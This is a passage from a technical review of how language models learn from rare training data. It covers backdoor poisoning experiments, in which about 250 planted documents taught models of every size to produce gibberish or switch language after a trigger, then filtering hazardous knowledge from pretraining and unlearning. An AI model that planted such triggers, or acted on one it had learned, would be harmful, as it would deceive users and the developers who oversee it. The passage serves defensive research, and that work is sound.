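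The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters and 100, 250 or 500 planted documents. Each combination had three runs with different random seeds. The main models trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, the Chinchilla amount. To detect the fault, the researchers compared the perplexity of a model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, so it is higher for more random text. They considered a rise of 50 a clear breakdown.

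With 250 planted documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, and with 100 the fault didn't develop. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 percent of the largest model's, a share more than 20 times smaller. Models of all sizes also developed the fault after seeing roughly the same number of planted documents, especially in the runs with 500.

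Souly and colleagues also trained the two smaller model sizes on half and double the usual amount of data. Within each size, the planted documents worked about equally well, although their share of the data varied by a factor of four. This is their best evidence against dilution. In another experiment, they continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model to make a trigger switch its output from English to German. Planted text made up between 0.1 and 5 percent of the data, and success depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on so far. But this continued training lasted only 300 steps, which left little time for forgetting.

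Souly and colleagues then trained some of the German-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps. The fault faded slowly and unevenly. All the models switched languages almost every time at the start. In one model, the rate of switching fell faster at first than in another, but was higher after 3,000 steps. With only three cases, they draw no conclusion about the cause. This experiment doesn't show whether such faults also survive post-training.

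The number of examples needed can also be higher than 250. *SilentCall* (2026) tested a different hidden fault, which a model learned during fine-tuning, a short later phase of training. It found that learning the fault took about 750 to 1,000 examples, and that the number of examples mattered but their share of the data didn't.

### Why most of these results are compatible

Souly and colleagues' main experiment changed the size of the model and the corpus together, while Hubble's dilution experiment changed only the corpus. Bordt and colleagues did both, using ordinary test questions with no trigger. When their models grew along with the data, at 20 tokens per parameter, the copies raised accuracy by these amounts:

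| Parameters | 4 copies | 12 copies | 144 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | 6 points | 15 points | 54 points |
| 350 million | 11 points | 25 points | 51 points |
| 774 million | 16 points | 32 points | 47 points |
| 1.6 billion | 16 points | 30 points | 43 points |

Each question's share of the corpus is about 13 times smaller in the last row than in the first, yet the effect of 4 copies is more than twice as large. The last column falls because all four models answered about 95 percent of the most repeated questions correctly, and the larger models had less room to improve. So a fixed number of copies can keep its effect as the corpus grows, even without a distinctive trigger, as long as the model grows too.

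The forgetting curves suggest why. If a model with ten times as many parameters takes ten times as many tokens to forget, it keeps the same fraction of each gain when trained on ten times as much data. The larger gain per exposure that Chang and colleagues found would further increase the amount it retains.

Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Why Larger Models Learn More*, offer an explanation for the longer memory. They trained OLMo models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters on web text mixed with rare examples of artificial tasks, such as comparing two tokens according to an invented order. Only the larger models learned the rarest tasks. When the training data included 100 examples of the comparison task every 100 batches, the larger models retained more of what they had learned from one set of examples to the next. In a model with 20 million parameters, the gradient from ordinary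 text often overlapped with the direction that mattered for the task, so training on that text kept disrupting what the model had learned. In a model with 1 billion parameters, there was almost no overlap. They argue that a large model soon learns the common material well, so that material then produces only weak gradients that don't disrupt the rare task.

They also kept the task's share of the training data constant and varied only the spacing, from one example in every batch to 100 examples in every hundredth batch. Longer gaps led to a higher loss, so even the share doesn't completely determine what a model learns.

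The work on critical shares fits this picture better when the shares are compared per item. In the 70-million-parameter model, 320,000 biographies had to make up about 30 percent of the data, or roughly one millionth for each person. The planted documents in the 13-billion-parameter model all taught one association and made up 1.6 millionths of the data, which is a tiny share of the corpus but more than each person needed in the smaller model.

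The formula for the critical share predicts that a fixed count should be enough for larger models. If the corpus grows in proportion to the model, the share of a fixed count falls as $M^{-1}$, while the critical share falls faster, as $M^{-(\alpha+1)}$. In the results, however, the critical share per person fell only about threefold between 70 and 410 million parameters, a sixfold increase in model size. If that slower decline continued, a fixed count would eventually become too small. But two models with different numbers of people in their training data are a weak basis for estimating an exponent.

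A reasonable way to combine these findings is to weight each exposure by how much of it survives, and to measure time in tokens per parameter:

$$\text{effective exposures} \approx \sum_i R\!\left(\frac{t_i}{N}\right)$$

Here $t_i$ is the number of tokens after exposure $i$, $N$ is the number of parameters, and $R$ is the fraction retained. The formula is a sketch based on a few experiments, and $R$ would have to be measured for each kind of model and material. It still shows that the raw count carries over fairly well to a larger model trained on the same number of tokens per parameter, while the share is the better guide for a model of the same size trained on much more data. If the exposures are concentrated in one part of training, neither number is reliable unless you also know when they occurred.

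### The remaining disagreement

None of this explains why halving and doubling the data made so little difference to the planted fault. The models stayed the same size, so dilution should have had a visible effect, as it did in Hubble when the amount of data changed fivefold. The amounts of training were also comparable, at 10 to 40 tokens per parameter in Souly and colleagues' controls and about 12 and 62 in Hubble's 8-billion-parameter models.

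Dilution may have occurred, but the experiment was too coarse to detect it. In the invented calculation, 100 exposures score 34, 28 and 22 in runs of 5,000, 10,000 and 20,000 steps, while 40 exposures score 14, 11 and 9. If the fault needs a score of 15, then 100 exposures succeed in all three runs and 40 fail in all three, even though dilution lowers both scores by about a third. An experiment with only 100, 250 and 500 documents could miss an increase in the required number from 130 to 200. Perplexity may not reveal the difference either, because text that is already gibberish can't get much worse. Hubble's tests of loss and accuracy detect gradual changes better.

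The trigger may also keep later training from overwriting what the model has learned. Ordinary text hardly ever contains the trigger phrase, so later training may do little to change what the model does after it, whereas an ordinary fact shares its words with millions of other sentences. *Train Once, Answer All* offers some indirect support. Researchers appended different tokens to conversations in the training data and could later identify those conversations best when the tokens were rare. Bordt and colleagues likewise warn that their results on forgetting may not apply to random strings or unique personal details. But a direct test would plant both triggers and ordinary facts in the same models and vary the amount of other data, which none of these studies did.

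We also don't know whether the count of 250 holds for models that train for much longer. Llama 3 70B trained on about 210 tokens per parameter and OLMo-7B on about 350, many times more than the 40 that Souly and colleagues tested. Bordt and colleagues could no longer detect the effect of 12 copies of a test question in a model trained on 300 tokens per parameter. The planted fault might fade in the same way, or the trigger might preserve it. A developer who wants to keep something out of a model should assume that it would persist and not count on a large corpus to dilute it.

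The studies also disagree on two smaller points. Gu and colleagues found that batch size hardly mattered as long as the share stayed the same, whereas Chang and colleagues found much faster forgetting with small batches. The first study varied the batch size fourfold and the second sixteenfold, which may partly explain the difference. In Bordt and colleagues' models, questions whose copies happened to be spread evenly over training had the strongest effect, stronger than those whose copies happened to come late. In Hubble, copies packed into the last quarter of training had more effect than evenly spread ones. Both results could be true, because the random placement in Bordt and colleagues' study produces only mild clustering. Regular repetition may help a model remember, but enough copies packed into the end of training may have a larger effect.

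## Setting a filter for hazardous data and estimating what it leaves behind

Developers usually measure filter recall over a whole subject, such as biological weapons, but a filter with high recall can still leave many mentions of a particular fact. Setting up a filter therefore includes working out a residual count for each fact that matters:

1. Define the unwanted knowledge and choose a test that measures it.
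2. Label examples of unwanted text, and of harmless text on similar subjects.
3. Choose between removing whole documents and removing individual tokens.
4. Set the threshold, which is the score above which the filter removes something.
5. Estimate filter recall, separately for each language and type of source.
6. Count the documents that state each fact, work out how many the filter will miss, and multiply by the number of epochs.

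### Defining the knowledge and labelling examples

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text related to biological weapons out of the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They defined the unwanted knowledge using the public multiple-choice test WMDP-Bio and 24,453 scientific papers on the same topics. Another 66,360 papers on general biology served as harmless examples. A filter built only from papers may miss the same knowledge in a lecture or a news article, so they had a language model rewrite papers as lectures, articles and exams, and had a larger model label about 75,000 web pages.

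The filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model extracted from the hazardous papers. Documents with fewer than two of these terms, about 92 percent of the pretraining data, stay in the corpus without further checks. In the second stage, a small classifier model estimates the probability that each remaining document is hazardous. Because the classifier processes only about 8 percent of the data, the whole filter took less than 1 percent as much computing power as training.

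*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter built at Anthropic for text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The team had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write some by answering hazardous and harmless exam questions. They used these to compare classifiers by F1 score, $2PR/(P+R)$, where $R$ is the filter recall and $P$ is the precision, the fraction of removed documents that are hazardous.

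The best classifier, a large model with written rules, scored 0.96. Running it over a whole corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers added it as a second step after a smaller classifier that had scored 0.94. The model trained on the resulting data did slightly better on the hazardous test than a model trained without any filter, although the smaller classifier worked well alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents, so a developer should test a filter on labelled pages from the actual corpus.

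### Removing documents or tokens

A long article about vaccines may contain one paragraph that the developer wants to remove. A document filter has to delete the whole article or keep the paragraph, while a token filter can remove the paragraph alone. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) compared the two methods using medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on educational web pages and tried to remove medicine while keeping biology.

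The study tested two kinds of token filtering. Loss masking leaves the medical tokens in the text as context but doesn't train the model to predict them. Token removal also replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never processes them.

Because labelling tokens by hand would be very slow, Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable topic. They chose 600 medical features and labelled a token as medical if at least two of these were unusually active on it. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens on which any medical feature was active, so that it covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just "catheter". Finally, they trained a small classifier that needed little compute on these labels and ran it over the whole corpus.

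For the same reduction in medical knowledge, token filtering preserved more knowledge of biology than document filtering. The researchers measured how far filtering set a model back as a compute slowdown, $C/C'$, where $C$ is the compute used to train the filtered model and $C'$ is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach the same loss on medical text. For the largest models, the slowdown was about 30 with document filtering and over 7,000 with token removal.

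The figure of 7,000 is less certain. An unfiltered model trained with so little computing power would have only about 20 million parameters, far fewer than the smallest model in the main experiment, so the figure probably depends on extending a trend line.

Other tests gave similar results. The largest models scored near chance on two medical exams with either token or document filtering. On free-response questions about common health topics, the models trained with token filtering were correct 10 to 20 times less often than the unfiltered model, while document filtering reduced accuracy less.

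Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, repeated the comparison with models of up to 1 billion parameters. When each method removed about 20 percent of the tokens, document filtering raised the loss on correct answers to medical questions by 1.27, and token filtering by 3.04. But token filtering did more damage to biology, where it raised the loss by 1.01, compared with 0.44 for document filtering. A developer who wants the model to keep its knowledge of a neighbouring subject should therefore test both methods at several thresholds.

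### Setting the threshold

Lowering the threshold raises filter recall and removes more harmless text. O'Brien and colleagues chose to err on the side of removing too much. In their usual two-stage filter, the classifier rejected a document if it rated any part of the text more than about 1 percent likely to be hazardous. A version with a threshold of 50 percent removed only 0.94 percent of the pretraining documents. Their strictest filter skipped the classifier and removed all documents with two or more listed terms, or 8.42 percent of the total. The classifier therefore rated only about one in nine of those documents as more likely hazardous than harmless.

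Rathi and Radford also tested the effect of wrong labels by randomly flipping a growing share of their best classifier's decisions and training models of up to 521 million parameters on the filtered data. A small increase in errors made an accurate filter much less effective but had little effect on a poor one. This makes sense, because raising the fraction of unwanted text that a filter misses from 0.1 to 1 percent leaves ten times as much of it in the data, while going from 20 to 21 percent changes the amount very little.

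A poor classifier can still work as a filter if the developer lowers its threshold a lot. It then removes nearly all the unwanted text along with much of the harmless text, but a large enough model can still learn most of the harmless material from what is left. In the experiments, lowering the threshold gave a better trade-off between medicine and other subjects as models grew, but it also made the models worse at everything.

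Removing harmless text may hurt large models more than small ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) found that, with enough computing power and a limited supply of text, models did best without a quality filter. Even pages with shuffled words helped. These experiments tested quality filters, not hazard filters, but they suggest that a large model could have learned from many of the harmless pages that a strict safety filter removes.

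### Estimating filter recall

A filter's precision is easier to check than its recall. Chen and colleagues read a sample of what their filter removed, but the documents that a filter misses are scattered through the rest of the corpus.

The term list in Deep Ignorance found 98.02 percent of the hazardous documents in a test set of papers and rewritten papers. The figure rose to 98.21 percent when the researchers added web pages, but they had taken these pages from documents that the list had already flagged, so it was bound to find them again. The new figure is exactly what they would get if the list found all 1,027 hazardous pages they added. Since the test included no hazardous web pages with fewer than two of the terms, it couldn't measure how many of those the list misses, and recall on the web may be lower.

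A fairer method is to read a random sample of what the filter kept. Suppose that a filter removes 1 million of 100 million documents, and half of the removed documents are hazardous. If readers find nothing hazardous in a random 10,000 of the other 99 million, up to about 30,000 hazardous documents could remain among them (at 95 percent confidence), and recall could be as low as 94 percent. To show that recall is at least 99 percent, they would have to read about 59,000 documents without finding a hazardous one.

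Sampling mostly from documents that scored just below the threshold finds more of the filter's missed hazardous documents for the same effort, but it overlooks those the classifier scored very low, such as documents in a language it can't handle. It helps to build a second filter by a different method and check what fraction of the truly hazardous documents it finds were also caught by the first. This fraction is an estimate of the first filter's recall, and it will be too high if both filters have the same weaknesses.

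A developer can also search the filtered corpus for a particular fact and count the occurrences that remain, without estimating the filter's recall. This works only for facts that the developer knows to look for.

### From filter recall to a residual count

If a fact appears in several groups of documents, such as different languages or types of source, its residual count is on average

$$\text{residual count} = \sum_g e_g\,n_g\,(1-r_g)$$

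where $n_g$ is the number of documents in group $g$ that state the fact, $r_g$ is the filter recall for that group, and $e_g$ is the number of epochs. (This counts one exposure per document in each epoch.)

Suppose a fact is stated in 300 documents, a filter has 99 percent recall, and the model trains for one epoch. The simplest assumption is that the filter has a 1 percent chance of missing each document, independently of the others. On average, it then leaves three mentions of the fact.

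A filter's errors are rarely independent. A classifier gives identical copies the same score, so it removes all of them or none. It may also miss a whole language. Suppose the filter finds none of the hazardous documents in Portuguese but 99.5 percent of those in other languages, and only 0.5 percent of all hazardous documents are in Portuguese. Its overall recall is still 99 percent. But if 40 of the 300 documents that state a particular fact are in Portuguese, about 41 of the 300 remain.

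| Type of error | Mentions left on average | Range of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Independent for each of the 300 documents | 3 | None in 5% of cases, six or fewer in 97% |
| Same result for all copies, with six texts of 50 copies each | 3 | None in 94% of cases, 50 or more in 6% |
| All 40 Portuguese documents missed | 41 | Always at least 40 |

A filter that systematically misses one kind of wording has the same effect as one that misses a language. For example, a filter that relies on technical terms may miss every page that explains the fact in everyday words.

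Each epoch repeats any hazardous text the filter missed. Filtering can also add a few exposures, because developers often make up for the removed text by training longer on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models for slightly more than one epoch for this reason.

Facts with the most mentions are the most likely to survive a filter, because the number of mentions left behind is proportional to the original number. For illustration, the last column of this table assumes that a model needs 30 exposures to learn a fact.

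| Documents stating the fact | Left by a filter with 99% recall | Chance that none are left | Recall needed to leave 30 or fewer on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 90% | No filter needed |
| 300 | 3 | 5% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 100 | Practically zero | 99.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | Practically zero | 99.997% |

Recall may also be lower than average for common facts, because they appear in more languages and more kinds of text, often in passing in an otherwise harmless novel or news report. But anyone can look up a fact that appears in a million documents, so removing it from a model does little for safety. Filtering is more useful for specialist knowledge that appears in a few hundred papers, provided it also catches every copy, translation and summary of those papers.

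### What filtered models still know

O'Brien and colleagues trained each of their models on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion of which were an annealing phase with more scientific text. They tested the models on WMDP-Bio in two formats. The multiple-choice prompt included four answers, and the model picked one. The completion prompt included only the question, and the researchers checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability. Random guessing scores 25 percent in both formats.

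| Filter in pretraining | Filter in annealing | Multiple choice | Completion | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Term list only | Term list only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Term list only | Two-stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |
| Two-stage | Two-stage | 35.3% | 25.7% | 57.4% |
| Two-stage | Term list only | 36.8% | 25.2% | 56.2% |

All the filtered models scored about as well as guessing on the completion version. The higher multiple-choice scores probably come partly from clues in the answers. Always choosing the longest answer gives a score of 46 percent on the original test. The researchers had therefore removed the questions that three other models could all answer from the answer choices alone, but subtler clues may remain.

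The models largely kept their general abilities. The last column averages four tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading. Only the strictest filter lowered this average, by about half a point. That filter also lowered the score on the MMLU exam from 44.9 to 43.2 percent. Some of this loss may come from the exam's biology questions, since biology is close to the filtered subject.

A filtered model that scores at chance may still know some of the facts. If it knew 2 percent of the answers and guessed the rest, it would score 26.5 percent, which is hard to distinguish from 25 percent on a test of 1,076 questions. Those 2 percent could be the facts that appear most often in the filtered data. The unfiltered model also scored only 11 points above chance, so it didn't know much of this material either.

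The same is true of the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment. Their filter reduced the score on a multiple-choice test of weapons knowledge from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. They call this a 33 percent reduction because the model trained on unfiltered data scored 8.7 points above chance, and filtering removed 2.9 of those points.

Filtering doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers, and the filtered models answered well when the prompt included the right abstract. A model with a search tool could therefore look up what the filter removed, though they point out that the user could do the same search without the model. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles the model's internal processing of hazardous text, did prevent the models from using the abstracts.

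### Whether larger models need better filters

In Rathi and Radford's experiments, the compute slowdown increased with model size, which seems to suggest that larger models need less careful filtering. But the slowdown is relative to an unfiltered model, which also improves with size. A simplified calculation shows the difference. Suppose the loss on medical text is $aC^{-\alpha}$ without a filter and $a'C^{-\beta}$ with one, where $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$ because the filtered models improve more slowly. The slowdown is then

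$$\frac{C}{C'} = \left(\frac{a'}{a}\right)^{1/\alpha} C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}$$

This increases with $C$, although the filtered model's loss on medical text keeps falling. So a larger filtered model can be further behind its unfiltered counterpart and still contain more medical knowledge than a smaller filtered model.

Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse, because sufficiently capable models might learn dangerous skills from the few samples that slip through a filter or from a few examples in the prompt. They recommend testing this on models with more than 7 billion parameters. There is some reason for concern, since about 250 planted documents affected models of very different sizes, and evidence suggests that larger models retain more from rare examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still lists as an open question whether larger models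 need more extensive filtering. Until there is better evidence, it is safer to assume that a number of leftover samples that was harmless in a small model could be enough to teach a large one dangerous skills.

### Confining what the filter misses

Another approach is to train on the unwanted text but confine what the model learns from it to parameters that the developer can delete. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, call their version of this *selective gradient masking*. They reserved about 3 percent of the units in each layer of a model for the unwanted knowledge and divided the training data into three groups:

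- **Text labelled as unwanted** updates only the reserved parameters. The training program computes the gradient as usual but sets it to zero for all the others.
- **Text labelled as harmless** updates only the ordinary parameters. The reserved ones are switched off, so the model learns to work without them.
- **Unlabelled text** updates everything, as in normal training.

After training, the developer sets the reserved parameters to zero. This method has an advantage over filtering because it also confines much of what the model learns from unlabelled unwanted text to these parameters. They have already learned to process such text, so they respond to it strongly and receive most of the update.

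To test this, Shilov and colleagues trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. They left some of the Spanish text unlabelled and defined *leakage* as the fraction of this text that would have taught an ordinary model the same amount of Spanish. In one run with a 64-million-parameter model, they left 144 million tokens of Spanish unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved parameters, the model did as well on Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, which is a leakage of 0.7 percent. With a filter, leakage is 100 percent by definition, because the model learns as usual from any text the filter misses.

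Leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 percent as long as no more than 40 percent of the Spanish text was unlabelled, and it was lower in larger models. If the same rate applied to facts, 100 missed mentions would have the effect of one or two, but the rate probably doesn't apply, because almost every word of a Spanish story shows what language it is in, whereas a hazardous sentence in a news report is surrounded by ordinary text.

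A more realistic test used a model of 254 million parameters trained on Wikipedia, with biology as the unwanted subject. The researchers compared masking with a filter that removed only biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry, and earth and environmental science. Masking removed more biology than either filter and preserved more of the neighbouring subjects than the stricter one. It needed about 5 or 6 percent more computing power than normal training to reach the same general performance. These models are small, and biology made up 3.7 percent of the text, a much larger share than most hazardous subjects would have.

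Masking works best from the start of training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) adapts it to models that already have the unwanted knowledge. Because masking only blocks new learning, using it alone left more of this knowledge in the ordinary parameters than a version with extra steps to move the knowledge out.

Glarou and Jaggi trained normally on filtered data but, after every 50 steps, added one step that raised the loss on the most clearly medical of the removed documents. In their largest model, this increased the loss on medical answers by 4.09, compared with 1.27 for filtering alone, and it harmed knowledge of biology less than token filtering did. It also made the medical knowledge harder to restore through further training.

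Adding false information has been less successful. When O'Brien and colleagues added papers rewritten to contain deliberate errors to the annealing data, their filtered models often scored higher on the test of hazardous knowledge. The researchers suspect that the texts made the models familiar enough with biology to use clues in the questions.

### Inferring removed facts from what remains

Models can work out removed facts from the remaining text, according to a common objection to filtering. How serious this is depends on the kind of fact. A model can't deduce an arbitrary detail, such as which of 500 samples gave the best result in an unpublished experiment. It may be able to deduce a consequence of textbook chemistry, and removing everything relevant would mean filtering out the textbook too.

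Sometimes a model seems to have inferred information that was filtered out, but actually learned it from text the filter missed. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, which learned some French from short quotations in the English pages its developers had selected. Likewise, models that completed passages without having trained on exact copies turned out to have trained on near-duplicates. It is therefore important to search the filtered corpus for remaining statements of a fact before concluding that a model inferred it.

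The best evidence that filtered models can produce something that wasn't in their training data comes from image generators. *No Safe Dose* (2026) trained some on the pictures left after a filter removed everything it flagged as unsafe, and they still produced some unsafe images. The filter had missed too few unsafe pictures to explain this, so the models were probably combining harmless elements. Facts are different, because knowing about two substances separately doesn't tell you what happens when they are mixed.

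The completion scores in Deep Ignorance suggest that models with 6.9 billion parameters inferred very little. But the test measured the probability the models assigned to each answer, without letting them reason step by step. Today's leading models can do much more. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), GPT-6 Astra can find previously unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems, given the right tools and access. Because those flaws were unknown, there were no descriptions of them for a filter to remove. The objection is therefore strong for skills such as hacking, where a capable model can discover what it needs, and weaker for facts that people established only through long experiments.

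### What developers disclose

In 2026, leading developers say they filter their training data for safety, but their statements are too brief to estimate how many hazardous documents remain. In the system card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI says only that it processed the data, partly to reduce personal information. In a training data summary for the EU, it lists "safety filtering" without describing it. For the earlier GPT-5.6, it mentions classifiers that help prevent or reduce the use of harmful content, such as sexual material involving minors.

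Anthropic lists "deduplication and classification" among the methods it used to clean and filter the data for Claude Opus 4.7. Meta describes data filtering as the first stage of the protections built into its model Muse Spark. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, sexual content and personal data, and promises tailored detection of individual harms in future.

None of these statements includes a figure for filter recall, precision or the amount of text removed. In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues made the same complaint about developers' statements.

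OpenAI has been somewhat more specific about gpt-oss, the models whose parameters it released for download in 2025. It reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear content that it had built for its earlier model GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that OpenAI also cut several biology datasets roughly in half. This roughly halves the exposures to a fact that appears only in those datasets. That could bring a fact with 40 exposures below the learning threshold, but one with 10,000 would still have about 5,000.

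## Unlearning frequent and rare knowledge

If enough examples get past a filter for a model to learn something, the developer can try to remove that knowledge by unlearning. The more often the training data repeats a fact, the harder it is to remove. After unlearning, a model may stop stating a very common fact but still complete sentences about it or rate it as true. Rare facts are easier to remove, but it is also easier to overdo the unlearning and leave the model worse on them than if it had never trained on them.

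### The unlearning objective

Most methods continue training the model with a loss that has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$$

The forget loss falls as the model gets worse on the forget set. The retain loss is usually the ordinary next-token loss on the retain set, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

The simplest forget loss, *gradient ascent*, reverses ordinary training. For a question $x$ with the answer $y$, the program minimizes

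$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \ln p(y \mid x)$$

This loss falls without limit as the probability of the answer approaches zero, so training keeps changing the model long after it has stopped giving the answer. Only the retain loss limits these changes.

*SimNPO* is a gentler version. In its simplest form, with an optional margin set to zero, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\ln\!\left(1 + p(y \mid x)^{\beta/|y|}\right)$$

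where $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer. This loss can't fall below zero, so the push fades as the answer becomes improbable. The setting $\beta$ determines how soon. Once each token of the answer is down to a probability of 1 percent, the push is a fiftieth of its original strength with $\beta = 1$, but still about three quarters of it with $\beta = 0.1$. SimNPO simplifies an earlier method, NPO, which measures the answer's probability relative to the original model.

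*Refusal training* is ordinary training on a new answer, such as "I don't know". It does not directly train the model to respond differently to other prompts about the same fact.

*Representation misdirection* (RMU) targets the model's internal activations instead of its answers. According to *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025), the forget loss steers activations on hazardous text towards random directions, and the retain loss keeps activations on harmless text close to their original values.

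Some newer methods also distinguish between the tokens within a text. *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest* (2026) weights each token separately in gradient ascent, so that training concentrates on informative tokens. But none of these formulas includes how often a fact appears in the training data, so a fact with 50 mentions gets the same treatment as one with 5 million unless the developer changes the settings or the number of steps.

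### Biographies repeated ten times as often

Krishnan and colleagues tested whether this matters. They trained four GPT-2 models, with 20 to 210 million parameters, on biographies of 10,000 invented people and on questions about half of them. They split most of the other people into a low-count group and a high-count group. Biographies of people in the high-count group appeared ten times as often, in varied wording. By the end of training, the models answered about 80 percent of the questions about each group correctly, although they had never trained on those questions.

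The researchers then unlearned one kind of detail at a time, such as the employer, for one of the two groups. The forget set contained only questions and answers, and the retain set contained the same kind of question about the first half of the people. They also applied the ordinary loss to the wording of the forget-set questions, since that wording did not need to be forgotten, and found that this made unlearning more stable. Afterwards, they tested the model by asking it the questions and by giving it the beginning of a biography to complete.

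In the 20-million-parameter model, gradient ascent on employers reduced question-answering accuracy to well below 20 percent for both groups. But the model kept about 20 points more of its ability to complete the biographies when the targets came from the high-count group. A developer who tested only with questions would have concluded that unlearning worked equally well for both.

Unlearning also harmed knowledge about people in neither set. Question answering about them fell by 25 percent and biography completion by 10 percent.

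Results for other details and for SimNPO were similar. Refusal training was an exception because it removed almost nothing, so the count made no difference. Biography completion never fell below 98 percent for either group. The models had never seen the sentence "I don't know" in training, and Krishnan and colleagues think the models simply memorized it as a reply.

Larger models kept more of the biographies in both groups while losing the answers to the questions. At every size, the high-count group was harder to unlearn. The largest model had only 210 million parameters, so these results may not hold for one a thousand times larger, but the trend suggests that question answering becomes a worse test of unlearning as models grow.

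### Real facts in OLMo-7B

For the second experiment, Krishnan and colleagues used an instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B and three sets of real facts. They sorted each set by how often the two names occur near each other in the training corpus, and compared facts from the top and bottom thirds:

| Facts | Median co-occurrences, low-count | Median co-occurrences, high-count | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
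| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |
| Assorted facts from Wikipedia | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |

"Low-count" is relative here. In the low-count third of the capitals, counts range from 1 co-occurrence to 44,341, for Aruba and Oranjestad. The experiment on capitals compares mostly common facts with extremely common ones. In the other two sets, all the low-count facts are fairly rare, with between 101 and 239 co-occurrences.

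The researchers made the model unlearn up to 100 facts from one third and used the middle third as the retain set. In one test, they reworded the question. In the other, they gave the model the question with its correct answer and compared the probabilities of "True" and "False" as the next word.

For the same damage to the model's other abilities, accuracy dropped less on questions about high-count facts than on questions about low-count ones. When the model did stop giving the high-count answers, its score on the true-or-false test stayed above 99 percent of its original value. A model that no longer names Beijing when asked for the capital of China may still mark that answer as true. Scores for low-count facts fell further on both tests. Refusal training followed the same pattern this time, so its failure in the GPT-2 models may be specific to models that have never trained on a refusal.

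The true-or-false test appears to use only correct answers, so a model that tended to answer "True" would seem to remember every fact. This tendency can't fully explain the score, which did fall for facts that appear rarely in the training data. Including wrong answers would have shown how much the tendency affected the score.

While searching for usable settings, Krishnan and colleagues saw the model collapse more often than forget effectively. They also found that unlearning harmed the model's ability to answer questions in its own words but didn't change its scores on short versions of two multiple-choice tests, including MMLU. A stable MMLU score is therefore weak evidence that unlearning did no damage.

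### Pushing rare examples too far

An experiment in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods* (Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues, 2024) seems at first to suggest the opposite. The researchers trained a translation model with 220 million parameters on English and German sentence pairs. They added groups of 512 more sentence pairs, with 1, 10 or 100 copies of each pair, and groups of random ten-character strings, copied the same numbers of times. Then they made one pass of gradient ascent over one group, without a retain loss.

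They compared each unlearned model with a reference model that had never trained on any of the added examples. The score compares the probability each model assigns to the examples, relative to other text. It is positive if some trace of the examples remains, zero if the two models match, and negative if the unlearned model assigns the examples a lower relative probability than the reference model does.

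More copies led to a higher score before unlearning, as expected. Baluta and colleagues say that unlearning more strongly memorized examples damaged the model more overall, which agrees with Krishnan and colleagues. But among examples that were hard to predict, those with more copies gave a slightly better trade-off between forgetting and translation quality. For these examples, the pass of gradient ascent didn't push the score below zero.

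The two studies mostly measure different things. Suppose a model that never trained on an example would have a loss of 4 on it, and that unlearning raises the loss by 2 whatever the count. (The numbers are invented.)

| Example | Loss before unlearning | Loss after | Distance from the never-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | 3.5 | 5.5 | 1.5 too high |
| Frequent | 0.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 too low |

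Krishnan and colleagues always count less remaining knowledge as better, so by their standard unlearning works better on the rare example. If the aim is instead to match a model that never trained on the example, the two results are equally bad, and slightly stronger unlearning would bring the frequent example closer to that target than the rare one. Both standards are consistent with frequent examples needing more unlearning.

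When a company removes a person's records for privacy, overshooting may make that person easier to identify, because the model then assigns those records an unusually low probability. The extra steps can also make the model worse on similar text. When Baluta and colleagues unlearned ordinary sentence pairs, the model also lost similar pairs from its training data, and translation quality fell quickly. The random strings took more steps to unlearn but hardly affected translation, presumably because they had so little in common with anything else.

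### Removing some texts and keeping similar ones

The Hubble models can be used to check for this kind of damage in a larger model, because Wei and colleagues know exactly which texts it was trained on and how often. They took passages from little-read books and biographies that each appeared 256 times in the 500-billion-token training data of the 8-billion-parameter model. Half of these texts were the forget set, and the model was supposed to keep the rest.

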